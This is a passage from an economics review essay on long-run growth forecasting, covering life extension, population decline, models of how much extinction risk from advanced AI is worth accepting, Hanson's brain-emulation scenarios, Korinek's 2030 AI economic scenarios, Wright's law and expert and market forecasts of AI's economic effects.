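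However, record life expectancy has risen more slowly since 2002 than the straight line implies. The line implies a record of about 90 years by 2024, but the United Nations puts the highest female life expectancy observed so far at about 86. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes a 2024 finding by Olshansky and other colleagues that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990, and that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

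Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied the average lifespan of people born in each year in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, it rose by 0.46 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years. Some of these methods would have underestimated the lifespans of earlier generations, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which have become so rare that reducing them further adds little to average lifespan. Those deaths have already been recorded, so a better forecast for old age would not remove that part of the slowdown.

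Gains have also slowed among older people, though not everywhere. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe. Men gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year until the mid-2000s but only 55 by 2018–19, and women's gains fell from 72 days to 35. The slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74 and was much milder in the regions where people live longest. Women's life expectancy in the best region rose by 48 days a year in the 2010s, about as fast as in the previous decade.

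A gain of 48 days is 0.13 years, almost exactly the UN's assumption for the most advanced countries and about half the slope of Oeppen and Vaupel's line. Between 2024 and 2100, the UN's pace would add about 9.5 years to life expectancy, and Oeppen and Vaupel's would add about 18.5. The lower figure seems the better forecast for a world without a treatment for ageing. Life expectancy has repeatedly passed its predicted limits, which is a reason to treat that figure as a central estimate rather than a maximum.

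### What longer lives do to output

Suppose a treatment raises life expectancy from 80 to 100 and births stay the same. The population eventually becomes 25 percent larger, because each person lives 25 percent longer. The effect on output depends on when people retire. If they still work from 20 to 65, they work for 45 years out of 100 rather than 45 out of 80. The number of workers does not change, and output per person falls by a fifth. If they work until 80 instead, they work for 60 years out of 100, and output per person rises by 7 percent. A treatment that slows ageing should make longer careers possible, unlike one that only keeps frail people alive, but pension rules might take decades to adjust.

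Longer careers also mean more research. If the number of researchers rises by 25 percent and p is −2, as in the American data, the idea production function implies that the level of technology will be about 8 percent higher in the long run. This assumes that researchers in their seventies are as inventive as younger ones.

People who expect a long retirement may also save more. In a Solow model with a capital exponent of one third, increasing the saving rate from 20 to 22 percent of output eventually raises output per worker by about 5 percent. But retired people spend their savings, so an older population may not save more overall.

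These gains are modest, and each happens only once. The direct value of being alive is much larger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives it from the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million for a typical 40-year-old American. Spread over 40 remaining years, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. About three million Americans die each year, so one more year for each of them would be worth $750 billion annually, more than 2 percent of GDP, even if none of them worked and GDP did not rise. The $250,000 figure is probably too high for years spent in poor health, which is a reason to value slower ageing above treatments that only postpone death.

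### When the population shrinks

Longer lives do little to solve the problem that low birth rates create for growth. If every woman in the world had 1.62 children, each generation would be about 77 percent as large as the one before, and the population would eventually shrink by around 0.9 percent a year. A population that shrinks at a constant rate contains only a finite number of people over all future time, so it can do only a finite amount of research.

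Let technology, A, start at 1 and grow 1 percent a year at first, while the number of researchers falls 0.9 percent a year. With m = 1 and p = −2, the idea production function gives

final level of A = (1 + 3 × 1% / 0.9%)^(1/3) ≈ 1.63

Technology therefore never becomes twice as good as it was at the start. If longer careers increased the number of researchers by 25 percent at every date, the limit would rise only to 1.73.

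If nobody ever died, each generation would add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, and the population would level off at about 4.4 times the size of the first generation. With a constant number of researchers, growth would slow, but technology would have no upper limit. A cure for ageing alone would only postpone population decline, though perhaps for a very long time, because accidents would still kill people.

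Technologies that raised births would address the cause more directly, and machines that did research could make population size less important. Slower ageing would have a larger effect if it also extended the years in which women can have children, but the calculation above leaves this out.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Some technologies could raise incomes and also kill everyone. Jones models a society that chooses how many years to run one such technology, advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk occur at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

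Another year is worth the risk as long as

1% × value of a year of life < 10%

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. Today the multiple is 6, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent. The society should start. As people get richer, however, extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

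How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let C be consumption relative to today. Jones compares several utility functions, including these two:

| | Slow decline in value | Fast decline in value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 6 + log C | 7 − 1/C |
| Value of a year of life | 6 + log C | 7C − 1 |
| Consumption when the society stops | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
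| Years of running the technology | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

In the left column, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so people always have a good reason to want more. In the right column, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so people already have six-sevenths of the most utility that consumption could give them, and they would be risking that for a small gain. With a risk of 2 percent a year, neither society would start, because the expected loss would be 12 percent. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

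Economists mostly favour utility functions like the one in the right-hand column, but new goods could make utility level off more slowly than these functions imply. A society that expects many new goods should accept more risk than that column suggests.

### When the technology also saves lives

Medical benefits change the answer much more than faster growth does. In a second model, Jones has the society face a single risk of extinction when it adopts the technology. With the faster-declining utility function, total welfare is proportional to

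7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is now the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and 0.01 is the discount on the future after allowing for births. With a death rate of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. Raising growth to 10 percent increases it to 341.7, a gain of only 5 percent. Halving the death rate and leaving growth alone increases it to 438, a gain of 35 percent.

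The society should adopt the technology if welfare after adoption, multiplied by the chance of survival, is above 325. If the technology only speeds up growth, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The first row below applies Jones's formula to a case he does not report, and the other two rows give his own results.

| Growth of consumption | Acceptable risk if the death rate stays at 1% | Acceptable risk if it falls to 0.5% |
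|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0% | 26% |
| 10% a year | 4.9% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30% |

Utility cannot rise above 7, so even infinite consumption is worth less than halving the death rate. Longer life avoids this limit because it gives people more years at whatever utility they have. If the utility function is instead very close to logarithmic, the society would accept a 35 percent risk for growth of 10 percent a year and a 93 percent risk for infinite consumption, even without any medical benefit.

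The figures in the right-hand column depend on an unrealistic assumption about ageing. Jones assumes that the annual risk of death is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In reality, adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, and halving them at every age would add only about eight years. Jones also gives a simpler example, in which everyone lives for a fixed number of years and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, while extending them from 80 years to 88 justifies a risk of at most 1 − 80/88, or about 9 percent.

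He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Many people would consider extinction far worse, and he acknowledges that this could justify more caution. In his model, giving more weight to the future by lowering the discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk of extinction. The risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they halve, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

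### Waiting to learn

In Jones's model, society knows the risk and has no reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead consider a technology whose danger is uncertain. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

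In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, does damage equal to between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and is irreversible in half of those sectors. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the technology is harmful falls from 20 percent to 8.4 percent after 20 such years and 3.3 percent after 40.

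A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The least vulnerable sectors should therefore switch first, and adoption should speed up as confidence in the new technology grows. If the new technology improves 2.6 percent a year and the old one 2 percent, only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology instead improves 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

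In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the harm it does is proportional to its power. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay at the start sacrifices little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. In either case, unregulated firms will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most vulnerable sectors until it has a longer safety record.

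The case for waiting depends on the assumption that evidence about the danger arrives at the same pace however few sectors use the technology, which they recognise as a simplification. This may be true of a chemical whose effects scientists can study in a laboratory. It is less plausible for harms that appear only when millions of people use something, because scientists would then learn more from a limited trial than from a ban. Their model also requires the technology to improve more slowly than the discount rate of 4 percent, so it cannot represent growth of 10 percent a year, let alone explosive growth. It also leaves out the consideration that matters most in Jones's model, that additional consumption is worth less as people get richer.

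Both models describe what a society should do. A forecaster using them to predict behaviour would also need to know who decides, and whether one country or company could go ahead while others waited.

### What long-run forecasts include

Long-run forecasts include ordinary improvements in health through their population projections, but they leave out a breakthrough against ageing. If such a breakthrough raised life expectancy by 20 years everywhere and reached everyone by 2080, the world could have about 2.5 billion more people in 2100 than the United Nations projects. Even if income projections accounted for the larger population, they would not include the main benefit, which is the extra years of life.

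In growth forecasts, the decline in births reduces the projected number of workers but usually not the projected pace of invention. In the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, for example, a smaller population does not slow progress at the technological frontier. A forecast that combines a population peak in the 2080s with steady technological progress to 2300 therefore assumes that a growing share of people will do research, that research will become easier, or that machines will take over research. The missing effect of fewer births on invention is probably the most important omission in a forecast without dramatic new technology, because birth rates have already fallen.

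Income projections leave out catastrophe almost entirely, because they describe only futures in which people survive. Some economists would interpret the constant 0.2 percent in the Environmental Protection Agency's discount rate as a rough allowance for extinction risk, but a constant cannot reflect a technology that raises or lowers that risk.

Adding fast growth to these forecasts without also adding catastrophe would make them more lopsided. Jones argues that AI is most likely to threaten human survival in the same circumstances where it could greatly raise living standards. If so, a forecaster who assigns a higher probability to explosive growth should usually assign a higher one to extinction too, unless there is a specific reason to expect the technology to be safe.

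## Scenarios built from one specified technology

Jones's models describe a dangerous technology by its effects on growth, death rates and the risk of extinction, with little detail about how it works. Robin Hanson complains that economists looking more than a few years ahead almost always ignore particular technologies and assume that broad trends will continue, even though some future machines are already foreseeable in outline. The people who do describe such machines, mostly engineers and science fiction writers, tend to combine reasonable physics with naive economics.

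Hanson assumes that one particular technology exists and uses standard social science to work out the consequences. The method doesn't help with inventions that nobody can describe yet, but it lets forecasters consider a technology that has had no effect on past growth figures.

### A world of brain emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies the method to brain emulations, which he calls ems. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working copy cheaply on a computer, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much. He then uses mainstream findings from economics and other fields to answer questions about topics ranging from wages to city planning. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

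Hanson concludes that wages would fall because ems cost little to copy. Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and the hardware to run an emulated accountant costs $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $39 an hour, so people keep making copies until an hour of accounting is worth little more than $1. Hanson estimates that once ems of about a thousand different people compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost. Ordinary humans couldn't live on such wages, so they would live on their investments or on charity. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, but he thinks that would take strong global coordination.

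Hanson's conclusion about growth comes from the same property. In an em economy, factories produce workers as well as machines, so output is limited by how quickly factories can reproduce everything they contain rather than by a shortage of people. One of his examples is a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in 33 days. He gets a similar figure by extending the pattern of his three growth modes, and settles on an economy that doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times larger after a year.

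Cheap emulation alone does not imply that output would double every month. In Hanson's own 2001 model, growth rises only to 45 percent a year, so output takes almost two years to double. Monthly doubling also depends on mines, power stations and building sites all keeping pace with the factories.

Hanson also expected ems to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks unlikely, since language models already do a good deal of professional work and nobody has emulated a human brain. His reasoning about wages could still apply to AI systems, which are also cheap to copy. But his predictions about the habits and social lives of ems depend on ems having human minds.

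### Caplan's objections

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016. He agreed with Hanson that futurism informed by social science deserves more attention, but called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of land or natural resources. Biological humans would also have to do any essential task that ems were bad at, and would do it at the usual human pace. Caplan expected ems to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth.

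In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. Caplan answered, again on Econlib, that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome obstacles at an accelerating pace. He put the chance of ems within a century at 1 percent, and the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling at no more than one in a million.

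Past accelerations support Hanson's case less than he suggests. World growth took about five hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, which gave people time to remove one obstacle after another. An economy that doubled every month would be growing more than 200 times as fast as today's. But a probability of one in a million is also hard to defend. Growth has risen by large factors before, and an economy that can manufacture workers could relax the constraint that most growth models treat as the limit, the supply of labour.

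Caplan's other main objection is that employers would copy docile workaholics and treat the copies as slaves, which would make most of Hanson's predictions about em society wrong. Hanson replies that the most productive people alive today are nothing like this, and that threats of pain seem to motivate people only in routine physical work. Caplan's counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked quickly and in fear of execution.

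They also disagree about what would happen to ordinary humans. Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because both would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan notes that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If a hundred generations of ems passed in that year, and each had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance that one of them would do so is

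1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Hanson answers that he offered only a reasonable hope, and that he can say little about what happens after the first year or two.

### Does a long chain of steps stay plausible?

A prediction that depends on ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, has a 35 percent chance of coming true. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to 12 percent. Readers tend not to notice this, because a detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay based on experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, warns that each added detail can make a forecast seem more plausible while making it less probable.

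Like Moll and Imas's five conditions, however, the steps are not independent. If ems are cheap and legal to copy, low wages become much more likely than they seem today, so multiplying separate estimates will usually give too low a figure.

Predictions in the same book can also succeed or fail separately. If ten predictions depend on the same premise but not on each other, and each has a 90 percent chance once the premise holds, nine of them should come true on average, even though the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. Hanson's conclusion about wages depends on little more than cheap copying and competition, while monthly doubling requires every essential input to speed up, because any that did not would limit growth.

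Caplan and Hanson tried to measure how much depends on a single premise. Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages from half of the book's sections and judged in *Hanson's Predictions* that about 80 percent of the claims were wrong. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, setting aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations, two of them as misreadings, and found that Caplan rejected 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Six of those rejections came from Caplan's view that ems would be docile, and without it he would have rejected only about a third of the claims. These figures measure agreement between two economists, since nobody can yet check the predictions. They show that one assumption about the character of ems can decide a large share of the conclusions while leaving many others unchanged.

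### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues apply the same method to AI, a technology that already exists. They assume three paths for AI's abilities and derive each one's effect on the American economy by the start of 2030. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The first step resembles Acemoglu's task formula:

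rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × how often people use it for them × gain each time

In the middle scenario, which Korinek and colleagues call "substantial", the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is a natural logarithm and corresponds to a productivity gain of 57 percent.

GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because moving tasks from workers to machines requires capital. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. With capital's share of income at a little over 0.4, this adds between 5 and 6 percent to output, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent. More than half of the gain in the substantial scenario therefore comes from investment.

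For wages, the model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers, and all other occupations. AI affects tasks only in the cognitive occupations. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cheaper cognitive work also raises demand for builders and electricians. Their wages rise because office workers cannot quickly move into those jobs.

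Unemployment depends on how slowly this adjustment happens. Each year, wages in cognitive occupations close half of the gap to the level at which everyone in those occupations would have a job. Until wages reach that level, firms lay people off. Laid-off workers can look for work in the other group, but their search there is only 17 percent as effective as in their old group in the mildest scenario, and 4 percent as effective in the extreme one.

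| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
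| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

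Some of these results depend heavily on assumptions that have little to do with AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If supply increased by only 1 percent, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below their path without AI, instead of 9.7 percent above it as in the baseline. The results for cognitive workers depend just as much on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42 percent in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

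In the extreme scenario, workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their total pay, and making up the loss would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this makes the adjustment look too hard. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that total labour income falls short of its no-AI level only in the modest one. He argues that much of the adjustment can happen over that time as older accountants retire and young people choose other careers.

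Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because their model has no advanced robots. Over ten years, robots could take over some of the physical jobs that Tabarrok expects young people to choose, so his extension is least reliable in the scenario where AI advances fastest.

### How far the model goes beyond labour automation

The model includes both AI that helps people and AI that replaces them. Helping people accounts for half of AI's work in the modest scenario and a tenth in the extreme one. Both kinds of use enter the TFP formula in the same way, as a lower cost of doing an existing task. The new tasks in the model give work back to people but add no new goods for consumers to buy.

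Faster invention has a small part. The model contains an idea production function in which research receives a given share of GDP, so research spending rises in proportion to output. In the extreme scenario this is about 32 percent more than without AI, or 0.28 in logarithms. Ideas get harder to find, so the long-run effect on the stock of ideas is

0.28 / 2.86 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. Most of that takes decades to arrive. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger, and its growth has risen from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year.

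Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. In their model, discoveries don't improve AI or automate anything, and research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed productivity gain on each task.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers try their own assumptions, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Such AI would presumably be useful in other research too, yet the growth of ideas in the scenario rises by only about a third of a percentage point. Slow experiments could explain some of this, but more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

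In the survey that accompanies the model, Korinek and colleagues asked Americans which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They then converted the number of tasks into a share of cognitive work. The published results suggest that each task counts about equally, adding roughly 7 percentage points to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. If a respondent expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries, the model therefore automates more cognitive work but includes no effect from the discoveries themselves.

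Korinek and colleagues list many other omissions, including catastrophic risks, politics, recessions and financial crises. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses. It gives no value to AI that people use at home, and it does not follow individual workers. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds that the model does not allow for opposition to data centres or a pause in AI development.

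This is still mainly a model of automation, with a good account of what happens to displaced workers. That focus may be reasonable for a forecast to 2030 in the modest and substantial scenarios, because new medicines and machines take years to test and build. It is harder to accept in the extreme scenario, where leaving out catastrophic risks also matters most.

The scenarios have an advantage over Hanson's because people can soon check the assumptions. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, its use and its effect on productivity are growing.

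### Estimating a technology's path from its costs

For now, the assumptions about 2030 are largely a matter of opinion. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Forecasters have better evidence for technologies that factories have made for a long time, because the costs of those technologies often fall in a regular pattern.

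In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent every time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this: the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far. At 20 percent,

cost after three doublings = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the original cost

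so three doublings roughly halve it. Halving the cost again takes another three doublings, by which time cumulative output is 64 times its original level. New products can therefore get cheaper very quickly, while the cost of an old one may hardly change in a decade. If cumulative output grows 40 percent a year, it doubles about every two years, and the cost falls about 10 percent a year.

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a simpler rule in 2016, in which the cost of each technology falls by its own fixed percentage a year. When cumulative output grows steadily, this gives the same forecast as Wright's law. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, went back to each past year in turn, made forecasts using only the data available by then, and compared these with what happened. The errors were close to what their theory predicts. In its basic form, the typical error in the logarithm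 of cost is

K × √(t + t²/n)

where K is the size of the random variation from year to year, t is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future random changes and the second from misjudging the trend.

Suppose a cost has fallen about 10 percent a year for 30 years, with random variation of about 10 percent. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37 percent of today's cost, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the actual cost will be between 25 and 53 percent. With only three years of data, the typical error would be 1.8 times as large. Farmer and Lafond used wider ranges than these because random changes in neighbouring years are correlated. In 2018 Lafond, Farmer and others tested Wright's law on 51 products and found that it also worked reasonably well.

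These tests do not prove that producing more of something makes it cheaper. Lower prices also make people buy more, which would create the same pattern. Which effect is responsible matters little for extending a trend, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to lower a technology's cost by subsidising it.

In 2022, Rupert Way and co-authors used cost trends to forecast the cost of changing the world's energy system. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries had become cheaper for decades, while the inflation-adjusted costs of coal, oil and gas had shown no comparable long-run decline. They extended these trends and concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the present system, even before counting the damage from climate change.

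They also checked the record of the large energy models that climate researchers use, collecting 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none was as high as 6 percent, but the actual fall was about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a drop of 23 percent, and the real drop was about 80 percent. Many of the models had built-in minimum costs or limits on how fast solar power could grow. Extending a fall of 10 percent a year would have come much closer, giving a drop of 65 percent.

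Solar power is a favourable example, as not every technology becomes cheaper. Nuclear power stations became more expensive in several countries as builders gained experience. Historical cost data may also include too many successes, because products that fail early leave only short records. A cost forecast also provides only the starting assumption for a scenario. Wright's law can help estimate when solar electricity will cost half as much as it does today, but not what new uses people will invent for it.

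The method also needs a product that someone is already making. AI chips have a production record that forecasters can extend, though chip cost is only one influence on how much work AI can do. No fusion plant has yet sold electricity commercially, so forecasters have no initial price from which to count the doublings.

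## What experts and markets expect, and how such forecasts have fared

Cost trends help forecasters predict when a technology will arrive, but not how it will affect a whole economy. Many estimate that effect from expert judgement or the prices investors pay for long-term bonds. Experts and investors can consider factors that no model includes, but their forecasting record is mixed.

### What five groups expect

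*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3 percent of those contacted completed it. The final sample includes 69 economists.

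Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe only abilities, so a respondent could expect rapid progress but slow adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

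Respondents then forecast average growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table combines the two kinds of AI expert.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030, everything considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
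| To 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| To 2050, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| To 2050, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists are more optimistic than most official forecasters. They project 2.5 percent growth for the late 2040s, while the two other projections Karger and colleagues found for that period were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. But no group's median is close to explosive growth, even assuming that machines surpass people at most tasks. The economists' most common reason was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

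GDP could miss much of a transformation, but the economists do not seem to expect large gains outside GDP. Americans rated their lives at 6.7 in 2024, and the economists forecast a rating of 6.7 for 2050, or 6.5 if AI progress is rapid. This is a crude check, because people may get used to better lives and rate them no higher.

The rapid scenario also includes much faster invention, which makes 3.5 percent look low. The survey's dates may explain part of this, since it covers growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not in between. Suppose that in 2030 a tool makes every researcher twelve times as productive, so a year's work takes a month. In the idea production function, with m = 1, p = −2 and 3 percent more researchers each year, idea growth jumps from 1 to 12 percent. It falls to 4.7 percent by 2035 and averages about 2.2 percent in 2045–49. The median economist expects TFP growth of 2.5 percent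 in those last years if AI progress is rapid. The forecasts are so far compatible with a burst of invention in the 2030s, though the economists' emphasis on slow adoption suggests that few of them were thinking of one.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to about 30 in a model from Epoch AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars of output by 2035.

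Several of the low forecasts are variations on one calculation. Researchers at the IMF and at the Penn Wharton Budget Model both used Acemoglu's task formula and his estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. At the high end of the range, Ege Erdil, the Epoch AI model's lead author, does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

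Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The models support this reading, since those that predict modest growth mostly assume AI with roughly today's abilities, while those that predict very fast growth assume AI that will do nearly all human work. For example, in a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 percent a year.

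Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and split the variance (how widely the forecasts are spread), comparing the rapid scenario with the other two combined.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
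| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty that individual economists report. Where economists disagree with each other, they disagree almost entirely about how AI with a given set of abilities would affect growth.

The last row is small for a reason that helps to reconcile the two conclusions. In a simple case with two scenarios,

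variance from disagreement about AI = (difference in growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities people assign

Economists expect growth to be about 1 percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, and the probabilities they give it typically differ from the average by about 0.1. Disagreement about AI therefore contributes about 1² × 0.1² = 0.01 to the total variance of about 2.2, or less than half a percent. If the economists instead expected rapid progress to add 15 points to growth, as Korinek and Suh's model roughly implies, the same disagreement would contribute 2.25, about as much as the entire variance now. Disagreement about AI thus adds much to the variance only among people who think that very capable AI would transform the economy.

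Cunningham's reading fits the published models, and Karger's fits the surveyed economists' answers. But the two readings also conflict. Cunningham's claim implies that economists who assumed the same AI would make similar forecasts. When the surveyed economists assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, and nearly all were far below 18 percent.

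Some of this could be disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so respondents may have imagined different versions of it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. In a model with weak links, growth differs enormously depending on whether AI can do all tasks or only most of them. A better test of whether economists accept the models' logic would be to ask them what growth would be if machines could do every task as cheaply as people.

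### Inferring expectations from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may deserve more attention than answers to a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose to infer them from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest model,

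real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + c × growth of consumption

where c measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1 percent and c is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A further 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would add about 1 point. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth may raise them while extinction makes shares worthless.

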